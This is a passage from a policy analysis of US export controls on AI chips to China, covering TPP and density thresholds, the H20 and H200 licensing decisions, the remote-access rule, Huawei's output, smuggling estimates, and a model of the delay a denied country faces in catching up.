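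How much this hurt a buyer depended on the share of time the chips spent exchanging results. Suppose that in training a certain model, H100s calculate for 0.8 seconds and then exchange data over the link for 0.2. With H800s the exchange takes 0.45 seconds, so each round lasts 1.25 seconds instead of 1 and the buyer gets 20 percent less work from the same number of chips. On the same assumptions, going from the A100 to the A800 would reduce the work done by about 9 percent. Programmers can often reduce the loss by having the chips keep calculating during the exchange. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

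In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link criterion in a second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Export Compliance Daily quotes the bureau's reason, which was that chips below the 2022 parameters were still useful for training. Chip redesigns prompted the change, which made the rule stricter.

### Performance density

With the link criterion gone, Nvidia might have tried to sell the same silicon in smaller pieces. The 2023 rule therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters. There were now two bands:

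- In the upper band were chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
- In the lower band were chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92.

Exporters could ship some of the chips in the lower band after notifying the government, much as section 1211 had allowed for computers.

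An H100 measures 814 square millimeters, so its density is 15,832 / 814, or 19.4. If a designer cut it into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would remain in the upper band. To get out of that band, the designer would have to cut the H100 into ten chips with a TPP of 1,583 each, and the buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips. The A100's density is 6.04, so officials seem to have based this limit on it too.

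| Chip | TPP | Density | Link (gigabytes per second) | License for China under the 2022 rule | License for China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Not yet on sale | Yes |

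Nvidia responded with the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3 percent below the start of the lower band, and its density of 2.9 is just under the 3.2 that would also have put it in that band. Because the thresholds no longer covered link speed, Nvidia could give the H20 the full 900 gigabytes per second.

### Memory and the H20

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP, but it can be the better chip for running a finished model. A language model produces its answer one piece at a time, each a word or part of a word, and for each piece the chip has to read the model's stored numbers from memory. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes per second and the H100 3,350, so if the numbers take up 70 gigabytes, the H20 produces up to 57 pieces per second for a single user and the H100 up to 48. When many users share a chip, it can handle their requests together, and the H100's faster arithmetic matters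 more.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended chip controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in an AI chip. The rule required a license for stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, as every stack then in production did. It was meant to deny memory to Chinese companies making their own AI chips, and it did not affect the H20, which Nvidia sold as a finished product.

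In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a license for the H20 and any other chip with similar memory or link speeds, because of the risk that they would end up in Chinese supercomputers. This was arguably the most technically sound of the changes, since it addressed what TPP leaves out, but it lasted about three months. In July the administration told Nvidia that it would grant licenses, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected the decision to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and AMD, its main American rival, agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of such chips to China. The H20's performance had not changed since April, so diplomacy and revenue must explain the reversal.

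### Worldwide tiers, announced and withdrawn

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have extended licensing to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers, much as the 1996 rules had sorted them into four. Most countries would have been in the middle tier, each with a general limit of 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule would also have controlled some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

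A national quota was new, since the MTOPS rules had limited only each computer's speed. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and from friendly countries angered by the quotas, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026.

Another January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), stayed in force. It targeted Chinese designers who had their chips made in foreign factories. It required those factories to presume that an advanced chip was above the threshold unless they could show otherwise.

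### The decision to sell the H200

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security carried this out through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15 (JD Supra, 2026).

The 2026 rule changed how officials judge license applications without raising the level at which an exporter needs a license. Officials would now decide case by case, instead of presuming a refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well inside both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, within 1 percent of the limit. Officials set that limit just above the MI325X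 to let it into China, after setting the 2022 threshold just below another product to keep it out.

An applicant had to meet several conditions:

- It could ship no more than half as many units of a chip to China and Macau as it had shipped to American customers for use in the United States.
- The sales could not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers needed.
- An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment.
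- The buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely.

The US government takes its 25 percent as a tariff, so the chips have to enter the United States on their way to China. Beijing reportedly worried that somebody might tamper with them there, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026).

The Commerce Department also offered a technical justification. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, as saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". But the decision followed an agreement between Trump and President Xi Jinping, as well as months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Huang argued, much as the computer industry had in the 1990s, that keeping American companies out of China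 would help their Chinese competitors.

The Senate attached the GAIN AI Act to its defense bill in 2025, but negotiators later removed it. The act would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones, and the supply conditions in the January rule resemble it. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block individual chip sales as it can block arms sales.

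### Licenses granted and chips delivered

In November 2026 the same committee published some licensing records, which are normally confidential. By May 11 the bureau had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). If all the approved chips were H200s, their combined TPP would be almost 14 billion, about 18 times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a typical middle-tier country.

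The bureau treated buyers unevenly. Tencent got all 150,000 chips it wanted, although the Pentagon had put it on a list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. Alibaba, which was not on the list when the bureau decided, got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted, Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026) reports. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the department had done any serious security review. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. The bureau replied that the January rule imposed significant security requirements on applicants.

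Few of these chips had reached China by the summer, mainly because of the Chinese government. In January 2026, Chinese officials told some companies that they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. By May, the United States had cleared ten buyers, but Nvidia had delivered nothing to them. On July 14, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, as quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

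China then started to issue import licenses case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that buyers had to keep most of the chips the United States allowed them to buy outside the mainland. In the quarter ended October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, or about 2.2 percent of its data-center revenue.

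Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and another 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026), citing Reuters. The 600,000 figure is hard to believe if Nvidia had already sold all of those chips, because even the full $2.4 billion in sales would come to only $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked most of the sales, or perhaps the figure is too high.

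On November 17 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, including those the United States had already approved. It did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Huang had resigned days earlier amid allegations about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. American officials were investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that week that the restrictions on older chips were sufficient.

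### Renting chips outside China

Chinese companies could use AI chips without importing them by renting time on chips in other countries. The 2023 rule barred exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not clearly cover a company that only rented time on them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly to serve such customers.

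The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted this business from November 19, 2026. An exporter needs a license to supply chips to a data center anywhere if it knows the center provides more than 12 million TPP of computing (about 758 H100s or H200s) to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments of these chips to Brazil, the four Southeast Asian countries and the United Arab Emirates, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

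The limit applies to the total across "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share work. This is roughly what GAO and the Livermore analysts found missing from the MTOPS rules. A Chinese customer could apparently still rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centers, but it would struggle to train one large model on all of them. Even if the limit stays the same, it will allow fewer chips as they become more powerful. If a future chip has ten times the TPP of an H200, 76 of them will exceed 12 million.

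Some customers reacted at once, including the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI, which canceled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC reportedly held back some shipments to Chinese customers, because another part of the rule tightened the presumption for foreign factories.

The legal basis is less secure. The bureau had earlier advised that providing computing power was a service outside its regulations, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have expanded its authority. WilmerHale infers in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the bureau thought it needed a new law. The November rule instead treats such rentals as having been violations since 2023, which surprised companies that had relied on the earlier advice. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing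 Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it.

### Did ordinary hardware move the line?

None of these changes was made because ordinary hardware had passed the threshold. The license level of 4,800 has not changed since October 2022, and the 2023 rule extended licensing to slower chips. The MTOPS level for civilian buyers in China, by contrast, doubled about every 15 months between 1996 and 2002. At that pace, a level of 4,800 would have reached about 29,000 by January 2026, and an H200 could have been exported without a license.

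Consumer hardware exceeded the threshold once. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,285. Officials in 1999 might have raised the threshold in response, but officials in 2023 left it unchanged, and Nvidia made a slower version of the card for China.

The text of the January 2026 rule also suggests that the H200 decision had little to do with what China could buy elsewhere. American regulations on supercomputers already provided for case-by-case review when an uncontrolled foreign product could do the same job. The bureau did not use that provision for the H200 and added a new one next to it. The new provision's conditions are also meant to keep sales to China from leaving American customers short of chips, a precaution that officials in 2000 would have had no reason to take with Pentium PCs.

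Kessler's remark about changes in technology has some basis, because by January 2026 the H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products. The idea seems to be that China can be allowed American chips as long as the United States has better ones. The American Electronics Association proposed a similar approach in 1990, with thresholds tied to the fastest computers on the market. Such a gap may preserve an American lead, but it doesn't show whether China could have got equivalent chips anyway, or what it could do with the ones it is allowed to buy.

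Politics and lobbying also helped raise the older thresholds. But ordinary computers in those years were becoming faster than the limits allowed, and a government that changed its mind could not have recovered the PCs already on sale around the world. By contrast, only a few companies could supply products like the H20 and H200, and Washington was still deciding whether to allow their sale. It stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, and it could go back to refusing H200 licenses.

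## Whether uncontrolled hardware is catching up with controlled AI chips

Refusing H200 licenses again would achieve little if Chinese companies could get the same computing power in other ways. The AI chip threshold is already too low by the test that Goodman and colleagues used in 1995. An exporter needs a license to sell China a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. But the Chinese company Huawei makes the Ascend 950, which performs a quadrillion 8-bit operations per second and so has a TPP of about 8,000.

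In the 1990s this would have been a strong argument for raising the threshold. A laboratory that could buy one PC of a given speed could usually buy a hundred, so the speed of the best PC available showed roughly how much computing power the laboratory could get. Speed is a poor guide for AI chips, because developers train leading models on tens of thousands of them and Huawei cannot make enough for its customers. The lower bound of controllability for AI therefore includes a total amount of computing power as well as a chip speed. Analysts measure the total in H100-equivalents, so a chip with half an H100's performance counts as half an H100. Like TPP, this measure does not account for memory, networking or software.

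### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025 (*Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, 2026). It estimates their combined performance at 880,000 H100-equivalents. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million much more powerful chips, with a combined performance of 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's total would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch AI's range.

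These figures come from a model of Huawei's memory supplies, but other reporting supports the total. *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, an article in Taiwan's United Daily News that relays The Wall Street Journal, also gives 1.5 million chips for 2026. Earlier estimates were often too low. One from June 2025, cited by The Wire China, put China's total production of advanced chips that year at 200,000. In December, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written by former National Security Council official Chris McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, assumed 800,000 for Huawei alone. McGuire called that assumption very aggressive, and it now matches Epoch AI's estimate. But he calculated that 800,000 chips would give Huawei only about 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025.

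Memory limits Huawei's production more than anything else. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up what remains in 2026. Half of this year's 1.5 million Ascend chips use a slower kind of memory instead, and only about 240,000 will have high-bandwidth memory made in China.

Huawei's newest chip, the 950, also has a lower TPP than its predecessor, the Ascend 910C. Epoch AI's totals imply that a 910C counts as about 0.8 of an H100 and a 950 as about half. Many 910Cs contained silicon from TSMC in Taiwan. The 950 depends much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, and Huawei made the chip's pieces of silicon smaller, probably because large ones are more likely to have defects. The 910C's performance therefore partly reflects what Huawei could get from abroad.

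With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's expected output. That share is up from about 0.5 percent in 2026, counted the same way, but a million is hardly more than Huawei is making in 2026 with foreign memory and slower memory included. Production could rise much faster after 2028. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory factories, Epoch AI estimates production of 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia's expected output in 2028 is still about six to eight times that.

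Huawei is closer to Nvidia in chips for running trained models, where memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The 950DT, the better version of Huawei's 950, can read 4,000 gigabytes per second from memory, more than an H100. Measured by memory speed, Huawei's output of chips with Chinese memory rises from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028.

In September, Huawei moved up the release of the training version of its next chip by nine months and admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors that Chinese chips were only two years behind American ones and that the real problem was production capacity. He expected the shortage to ease considerably after about five years. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese chips are three to four years behind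 in performance, but agrees that supply is the more immediate problem.

### How fast Nvidia's chips are improving

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 of Nvidia's data-center chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Their speed on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, or about 17 months. The best uncontrollable computers of the 1990s doubled in speed about every 18 months. Hardware is therefore improving about as fast as it did under MTOPS, but the fast-improving hardware is now the controlled chips rather than, as in the 1990s, computers sold in shops.

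The study also estimated how large a gap the controls create. Nvidia's B300, its best chip of 2025, has a TPP of about 56,000. That is 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, the best chip Nvidia could sell to China under the rules of early 2025, and 3.54 times that of the H200, which the United States agreed to allow that December. The gap per dollar is smaller. For the same money, a buyer in the United States gets 5.16 times as much TPP as a buyer of H20s, or 2.57 times as much as a buyer of H200s.

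Del Sozzo and colleagues state that these gaps assume effective controls and no comparable chips from other suppliers. Neither assumption quite holds. Some Chinese companies have smuggled chips nearly as good as the B300, and if they can buy Ascend 950s, the gap falls from 23.6 to about 7. The B300's score is also for calculations with 4-bit numbers, which are less precise, so its advantage is smaller in work that needs longer numbers.

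Huawei plans to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations. If it does, the 960 would match the H100, and the 970, due in late 2028, would have a TPP of about 32,000. That would be well above the 21,000 limit under which officials now consider licenses for China case by case. Performance would double about once a year from the 950DT in late 2026 to the 970, slightly faster than Nvidia's long-run average.

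Huawei may not keep to this plan. SMIC's next manufacturing process will fit only about 20 percent more transistors into the same area, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon into each chip. Epoch AI expects the gap with Nvidia's best chip to widen to about 17.5 times in 2027 before Huawei's later models arrive. But Nvidia's systems with the chip behind that forecast have reportedly been delayed to 2028.

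### Chips that China buys, smuggles or rents

China imported nearly $18 billion worth of H20s between their introduction in 2024 and the license requirement of April 2025. That was about 1.5 million chips, but because each has a TPP of 2,368, together they were equivalent to only about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

The lower bound excludes H200s because the United States can refuse to license them. Such political decisions can matter a lot. If the chips approved by May 2026 were all H200s, they would provide about as much computing power as everything Huawei makes this year.

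Smugglers have probably brought more AI computing power into China than it got from H20s. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its median estimate for the amount smuggled in 2025 is about three times that for 2024. The total would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China, but only about 3 percent of the world's.

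Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It also multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese gray market by the amount each one probably sold. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000, close enough to give the estimate some support, although some of the same chips appear in both sets of evidence. The biggest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which Epoch AI puts at about 10 to 80 percent.

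Trade records also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. But Nvidia told the Financial Times in 2025 that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

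Chinese companies could be renting more computing power abroad than they get from any of these sources. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post, puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents but says the true figure is unknown. The upper limit is everything American cloud companies have left after serving American AI laboratories, as if no one else wanted it. This part of the lower bound could also shrink if officials can enforce the remote-access rule of November 2026.

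| Source of computing power | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | Period |
|---|---|---|
| H20s bought without a license | 220,000 | 2024 to April 2025 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) | Through 2025 |
| Huawei's production | 880,000 | 2026 |
| Data centers rented abroad | Between 670,000 and 9 million | 2026 |
| Nvidia's production, for comparison | 23 million | 2026 |

The rows cover different periods, so they do not add up to a total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports a count of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including rented ones. It also estimates that China's AI companies would need 2.8 million for their work, but says this estimate involved a good deal of guessing.

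Gaming GPUs are the closest equivalent to the PCs of the 1990s, since anyone can buy one in a shop. In *Part III*, a report on verifying how people use AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) write that the best gaming GPUs are not dramatically weaker than data-center chips and may be better value. But they doubt that anyone could build a very large cluster from them. There are probably too few in the world, and anyone who tried to buy a large share would attract attention. A small group could easily get enough to run or adjust an existing model, and chip controls can do little about that.

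### Matching a cluster of 100,000 H100s

In September 2024 the largest AI data center in the world, Colossus 1 in Tennessee, had the computing power of about 100,000 H100s. The table shows how many chips of other types would match it in TPP.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| B300 | About 56,000 | 28,000 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 100,000 |
| Ascend 910C | About 12,500 | 127,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | About 8,000 | 198,000 |
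| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,285 | 300,000 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 669,000 |

Huawei will make perhaps 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, and matching a two-year-old American cluster would take about 60 percent of them. In practice it would take more, because chips in a larger cluster tend to spend more time waiting for one another. If the H100s do useful work 40 percent of the time and the Ascends 30 percent, the builder would need 264,000 Ascends, more than 80 percent of the year's supply.

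More chips also means more failures. Suppose each chip fails once in 50,000 hours on average, and the whole cluster loses five minutes restarting from its last saved result after each failure. The 100,000 H100s would have two failures an hour and lose 10 minutes of every hour. The 198,000 Ascends would lose 20 minutes. The 669,000 H20s would have 13 failures an hour and lose more than 60 minutes, so they would never finish. Engineers can avoid much of this by keeping spare chips ready and letting the rest of the cluster keep running, but that requires good software and still more chips.

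The extra electricity is easier to manage. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data center in Inner Mongolia that supplies 170 megawatts to older Ascend chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. At that rate, the equivalent of 100,000 H100s needs about 210 megawatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that Colossus used about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips in March 2025, or about 150 megawatts per 100,000 chips.

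Huawei tries to compensate for weaker chips with larger networks. Nvidia connects 72 chips in a rack so that all can exchange data at full speed, and Huawei already does this with 384 chips across 16 racks, though each link is slower. Huawei's next system will connect 8,192 chips, but data traveling between distant chips will pass through shared connections that may be congested. The system may work well for models that divide their work among many specialized parts, because the chips then exchange very small messages. Huawei has not published measurements of how well it handles other work.

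Software can be a problem as well. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascends but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. It had more success with V4, which it released in April 2026. Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, cites a Reuters report that Ascends did some of the training. It is unclear whether that included the initial training, which takes the most computing power, or only later adjustments.

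The Horinger data center shows that China can build large clusters, but about two years late. The site has roughly as much computing power as the largest data center of August 2024, and only 7 percent as much as Colossus 2, the largest today. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the world's largest data center has doubled every seven months since 2024, and at that pace it would roughly quadruple by then.

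A national total can hide this difference. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimated that China would have 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and the United States 14.3 million. It argues that it matters more whether China can bring enough of its chips together for at least one leading developer.

### The case that AI chip controls will fail like MTOPS

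James Lewis, in *H200*, argues that AI chip controls repeat the mistakes of the MTOPS era. He writes that buyers got around the MTOPS threshold by combining weaker chips, that officials had to keep updating it as hardware improved, and that it encouraged China to build its own chip industry. He expects chip controls to leave China with a stronger AI industry. He accepts that controls can make a rival's programs more expensive and its products worse, but he thinks these effects are too small to justify the damage to American companies.

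Combining weaker chips is a less effective way around export controls than it was in 2000, when the controlled product was a single powerful computer that a cluster of PCs could sometimes replace. Today the controlled chips are themselves used in clusters. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, about equally from better chips and from larger numbers of them. A Chinese developer who combines weaker chips is competing with American developers who combine stronger ones and can buy far more of them.

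Officials have also updated the AI rules several times, but not because ordinary chips had overtaken the thresholds. Lewis could point out that Huawei's Ascend 950 has now passed the license level, a TPP of 4,800. In the 1990s, requiring a license for a product had little effect if the buyer could already get a better one. But Huawei's customers are waiting for chips, so an American chip with a TPP of 5,000 would add to China's computing power even though Huawei makes a better one.

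More evidence supports Lewis on Chinese industry. Chinese companies supplied 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025, according to market figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Nvidia had claimed 95 percent of the market before the controls. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. As Huawei gains customers, more engineers also find and fix faults in its software.

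Huawei released the first version of its AI chip software in 2018, so the controls did not start this effort. Beijing has also pushed companies toward Chinese chips. According to United Daily News, regulators privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia, and a vice premier reportedly called those who refused Chinese chips traitors. Export controls strengthened the case for that policy, but Beijing might well have wanted its own chip industry anyway. For now, the extra orders cannot raise Huawei's output much, because it is already short of memory and manufacturing capacity, but they have helped raise the price of its chips by about 20 percent.

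*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British research institute Chatham House, makes a related case against treating chips as a permanent chokepoint. It argues that demand for AI makes smuggling profitable and that developers can improve models without more computing power. It adds that countries also compete to use AI throughout their economies, and that smaller models on ordinary hardware may be enough for this. The paper accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still released a strong model.

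The point about smuggling is partly right. A control that lets through a third of China's computing power is leaking badly, but it can still maintain a large gap between the United States and China. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Chatham House would keep controls on computing power and add identity checks for cloud customers and limits on who can use powerful models, because several controls are harder to get around than one.

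### Which differences will last

AI chip controls have some advantages that the MTOPS controls lacked. Dozens of vendors outside CoCom sold 286-class PCs in 1989, but the advanced lithography machines that print circuits on chips come almost exclusively from one Dutch company, ASML, as Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* points out. The United States and its allies keep the best of these machines out of China, so the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has to print the same layer several times with older ones. Its best mass-produced chips have about half as many transistors per square millimeter as TSMC's.

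All of this is well documented, but how long SMIC will stay behind is a forecast. Epoch AI thinks China probably won't produce its own advanced lithography machines before 2030, and analysts cited by United Daily News think it will take at least ten years. But Chinese manufacturers plan to increase their output of advanced wafers, the silicon discs they cut into chips, more than fifteenfold by 2030. Huawei also intends to stack layers of circuits, which would partly make up for larger transistors. It expects to sell its first AI chip made this way in 2030, about two years after Nvidia.

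Having few suppliers helps only if they and their governments keep cooperating. Toshiba and Kongsberg were among the few companies that could make their milling machines, but they sold them to the Soviet Union. Chatham House warns that Washington's policy changes make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that the controls can succeed only if they prevent large-scale smuggling and keep Huawei and SMIC from offering a real alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. It says that both will be very difficult and that controls can at best slow China down.

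Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any gap will last long. Their main historical example is Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which failed to keep the technology from the United States and continental Europe. But the technology took decades to spread, and even a few years' delay could matter in AI. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. It also expects growing Chinese memory production to narrow the gap in output by then, but not to close it.

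The demand for very large numbers of chips may be the least certain of these advantages. Today's leading developers want as many as they can get, and the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's shortage would matter much less if a cluster of 100,000 H100s were enough for anything a developer might want to do, because Huawei could already supply the chips for several clusters a year, each equivalent to 100,000 H100s.

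## What chip controls can do if more compute stops buying capability

Developers might stop wanting ever larger clusters for several reasons, and people tend to describe all of them as AI reaching a plateau. Each has a different consequence for export controls.

Larger training runs may bring smaller improvements. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. If ten times as much pretraining makes a model only slightly better, a country with a tenth of the chips will have a model only slightly worse. Denying it chips would then do little to hold back its most capable models.

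Algorithms and training data improve, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. A country under export controls can wait, then train the equivalent of today's best model with the chips it has. Denial therefore works only for a while. This can happen without a plateau, since the best models may still be improving quickly.

Developers are also moving compute from training models to running them, which is called inference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes methods that improve a trained model's capabilities by using more compute when it runs. As this shift continues, a chip shortage has less effect on whether a country has a capable model and more on how much work the model can do.

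Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for another. A cheap new model that matches last year's best shows that efficiency has improved, but not that a larger training run would have been a waste.

### The delay for a fixed capability

Suppose an American company trains the first model that can find serious flaws in software without human help. Four numbers determine how long a denied country needs to catch up:

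- R is the compute the American company used.
- F is the most compute the denied country can put into one training run at that time.
- a is the yearly efficiency gain. If a is 3, a third of the compute will be enough a year later.
- g is the yearly growth of F. If g is 2, the denied country's compute doubles every year.

After t years the requirement has fallen to R/aᵗ and the denied country's compute has risen to F × gᵗ. The country catches up when the two are equal, so

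delay = ln(R/F) / ln(a × g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the American company used ten times as much compute as the denied country has, and the denied country's compute doubles every year, the delay is about 15 months at a = 3 and 11 months at a = 6.

Most of the MTOPS cases fit this model. A country that could design a stealth bomber on a 189-MTOPS computer did not need to match the fastest American computer. Codebreaking is a partial exception, because the other side can use longer keys as computers improve. The main difference is speed. The formula gives almost four years for the navy whose hypothetical submarine-detection method needed 6,000 MTOPS, largely because that requirement fell by only 10% a year.

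The table shows how the delay depends on a, again with a tenfold difference in compute. For a model that takes 100,000 chips to train, the last column gives the time until 100 chips of the same kind could train an equivalent model in the same number of days.

| Yearly efficiency gain (a) | Delay if the denied country's compute doubles yearly | Delay if its compute does not grow | From 100,000 chips to 100 |
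|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 months | 25 months | 6.3 years |
| 6 | 11 months | 15 months | 3.9 years |
| 10 | 9 months | 12 months | 3.0 years |
| 20 | 7 months | 9 months | 2.3 years |
| 60 | 6 months | 7 months | 1.7 years |

Stricter enforcement has a limited effect because the delay depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides' compute. Cutting the denied country's compute to a hundredth of the American company's, instead of a tenth, only doubles the delay. Stopping its compute from growing adds ten months at a = 3 but only one month at a = 60.

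The controls may also account for only part of the delay, because the denied country might have had less compute than the American company even without them. If it had a third as much, it would have been about 7 months behind at a = 3, and the controls would account for the other 8 of the 15 months.

### How quickly the requirement falls

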